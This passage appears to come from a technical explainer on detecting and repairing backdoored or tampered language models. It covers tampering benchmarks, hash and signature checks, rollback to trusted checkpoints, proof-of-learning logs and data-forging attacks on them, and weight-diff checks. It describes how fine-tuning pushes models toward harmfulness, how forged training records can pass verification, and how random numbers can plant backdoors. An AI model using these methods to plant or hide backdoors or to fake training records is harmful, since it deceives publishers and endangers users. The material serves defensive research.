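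A larger budget is not always better, because even a model pretrained on data filtered to remove hazardous material reached 61.8% after 126 steps at a learning rate of 0.00003. The defender therefore needs to try several learning rates and compare the results with those of a clean reference model at each one.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, found the same dependence on budget for safety training. They tested 21 open language models against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful while lowering its score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Tampering could push every model above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

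Hossain and colleagues also tuned the settings of two defences against a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful examples. A defence called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82. They studied refusals rather than backdoors, but success against one attack is also limited evidence for a repair. Most repairs failed the relearning test of Min and colleagues, and a repair that passes has been shown to last only under the training used in that test.

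### Hashes, signatures and clean restarts

Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures are much better than geometry for checking whether a model file has changed and who approved it. A hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and with a secure hash nobody can feasibly make a different file that matches. If a publisher records the hash of an approved model, it can later confirm that its copy is unaltered. A digital signature also shows who approved the file.

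Hash and signature checks test a definite claim, have a negligible error rate and work even when the method is public. But they verify the file, not the model's behaviour. A supplier can sign a poisoned model, and an honest fine-tune will always have a different hash from its base.

The simplest way to recover is to discard the suspect model and return to a trusted checkpoint, using its hash to confirm that it is the right one. This removes everything the supplier did, so the defender doesn't have to look for traces of the backdoor. It also removes the geography training the publisher paid for, and the restored model is only as safe as the checkpoint.

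The publisher can then repeat the fine-tuning on data it has audited. This takes more work, and a careful attacker's poisoned examples may pass the audit. For unlearning, Thudi and colleagues describe a method called SISA that reduces retraining. Developers split the data into parts and train a separate model on each. When someone asks for an example to be removed, the developers retrain only the model that used it.

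### Training records and forged data

If the supplier does the retraining, the publisher needs evidence of what happened. In a scheme called proof of learning, the supplier keeps a log of intermediate checkpoints, the batch of data used at each step and the training settings. A verifier repeats a step from the log and checks that

‖θ(recomputed) − θ(logged)‖ ≤ ε.

Weight distance is a proper security measurement here because the verifier is checking a specific claim, that this batch turned one checkpoint into the next. The verifier can choose ε by measuring how much honest repetitions differ.

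The final weights alone cannot support such a claim, and Thudi and colleagues prove why for training on averaged batches. If a batch has b examples, the probability that its update differs from the average update by at least ε is no more than

σ² / (bε²),

where σ² measures how much the updates from single examples vary. With large batches, most updates are nearly the same, which is why forged training records can work. The theorem says that for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger one that a completely separate dataset can imitate. It assumes that the supplier can choose the batch size and draw as many new examples as it likes.

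In their experiment on a small network for reading handwritten digits, replacement batches of 1,000 images reproduced a training step with an error of about 0.000001. Honestly repeating the step may produce an even smaller error. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured the differences that ordinary hardware and software cause when a step is repeated honestly. Existing forgeries often left errors several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier with a strict tolerance would catch them.

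Suliman and colleagues also discuss earlier work by Baluta and colleagues, who argue that a verifier with the original hardware and software should accept no error. Baluta and colleagues prove that existing forging methods cannot meet that standard, but better forgeries may still be possible. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding a valid batch with exactly the same gradient is computationally infeasible, but have not proved it.

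*zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes verifying unlearning with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a verifier check a computation without seeing the private data. It includes countermeasures against two published ways of forging batches.

Even a sound training log shows only which data the supplier used, so the publisher has to audit those data as well. The publisher should also control the random numbers used in training, because a supplier can plant the hidden backdoor in simple networks by manipulating only those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply them or that several independent servers generate them together.

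### When there are no records

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model from a public hub often has no training log, no data and no budget for retraining. If the base model is available, comparing its weights with those of the fine-tuned model takes little compute and can still be useful.

The most reliable result is a distance of exactly zero. If a supplier says that it changed only the last four layers, the publisher can subtract the base model's weights and confirm that every weight outside those layers is identical. This is as definite as matching hashes, and an attacker who knows about the check cannot fake it. It doesn't show whether the changes to the last four layers are safe.

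Tests on the changed weights can help the publisher decide which models to inspect first. The publisher should also inspect a random sample of unflagged models, because an attacker may choose a kind of backdoor that the tests miss.

A flag is most useful when it leads to a specific test, such as adding the word "ledger" to the questions. If the test triggers a backdoor, that is direct evidence that the backdoor exists, whatever the error rate of the method that raised the flag. If the test finds nothing but a hidden backdoor could do serious harm, returning to the trusted base model is safer than relying on a normal-looking distance or a flat path.
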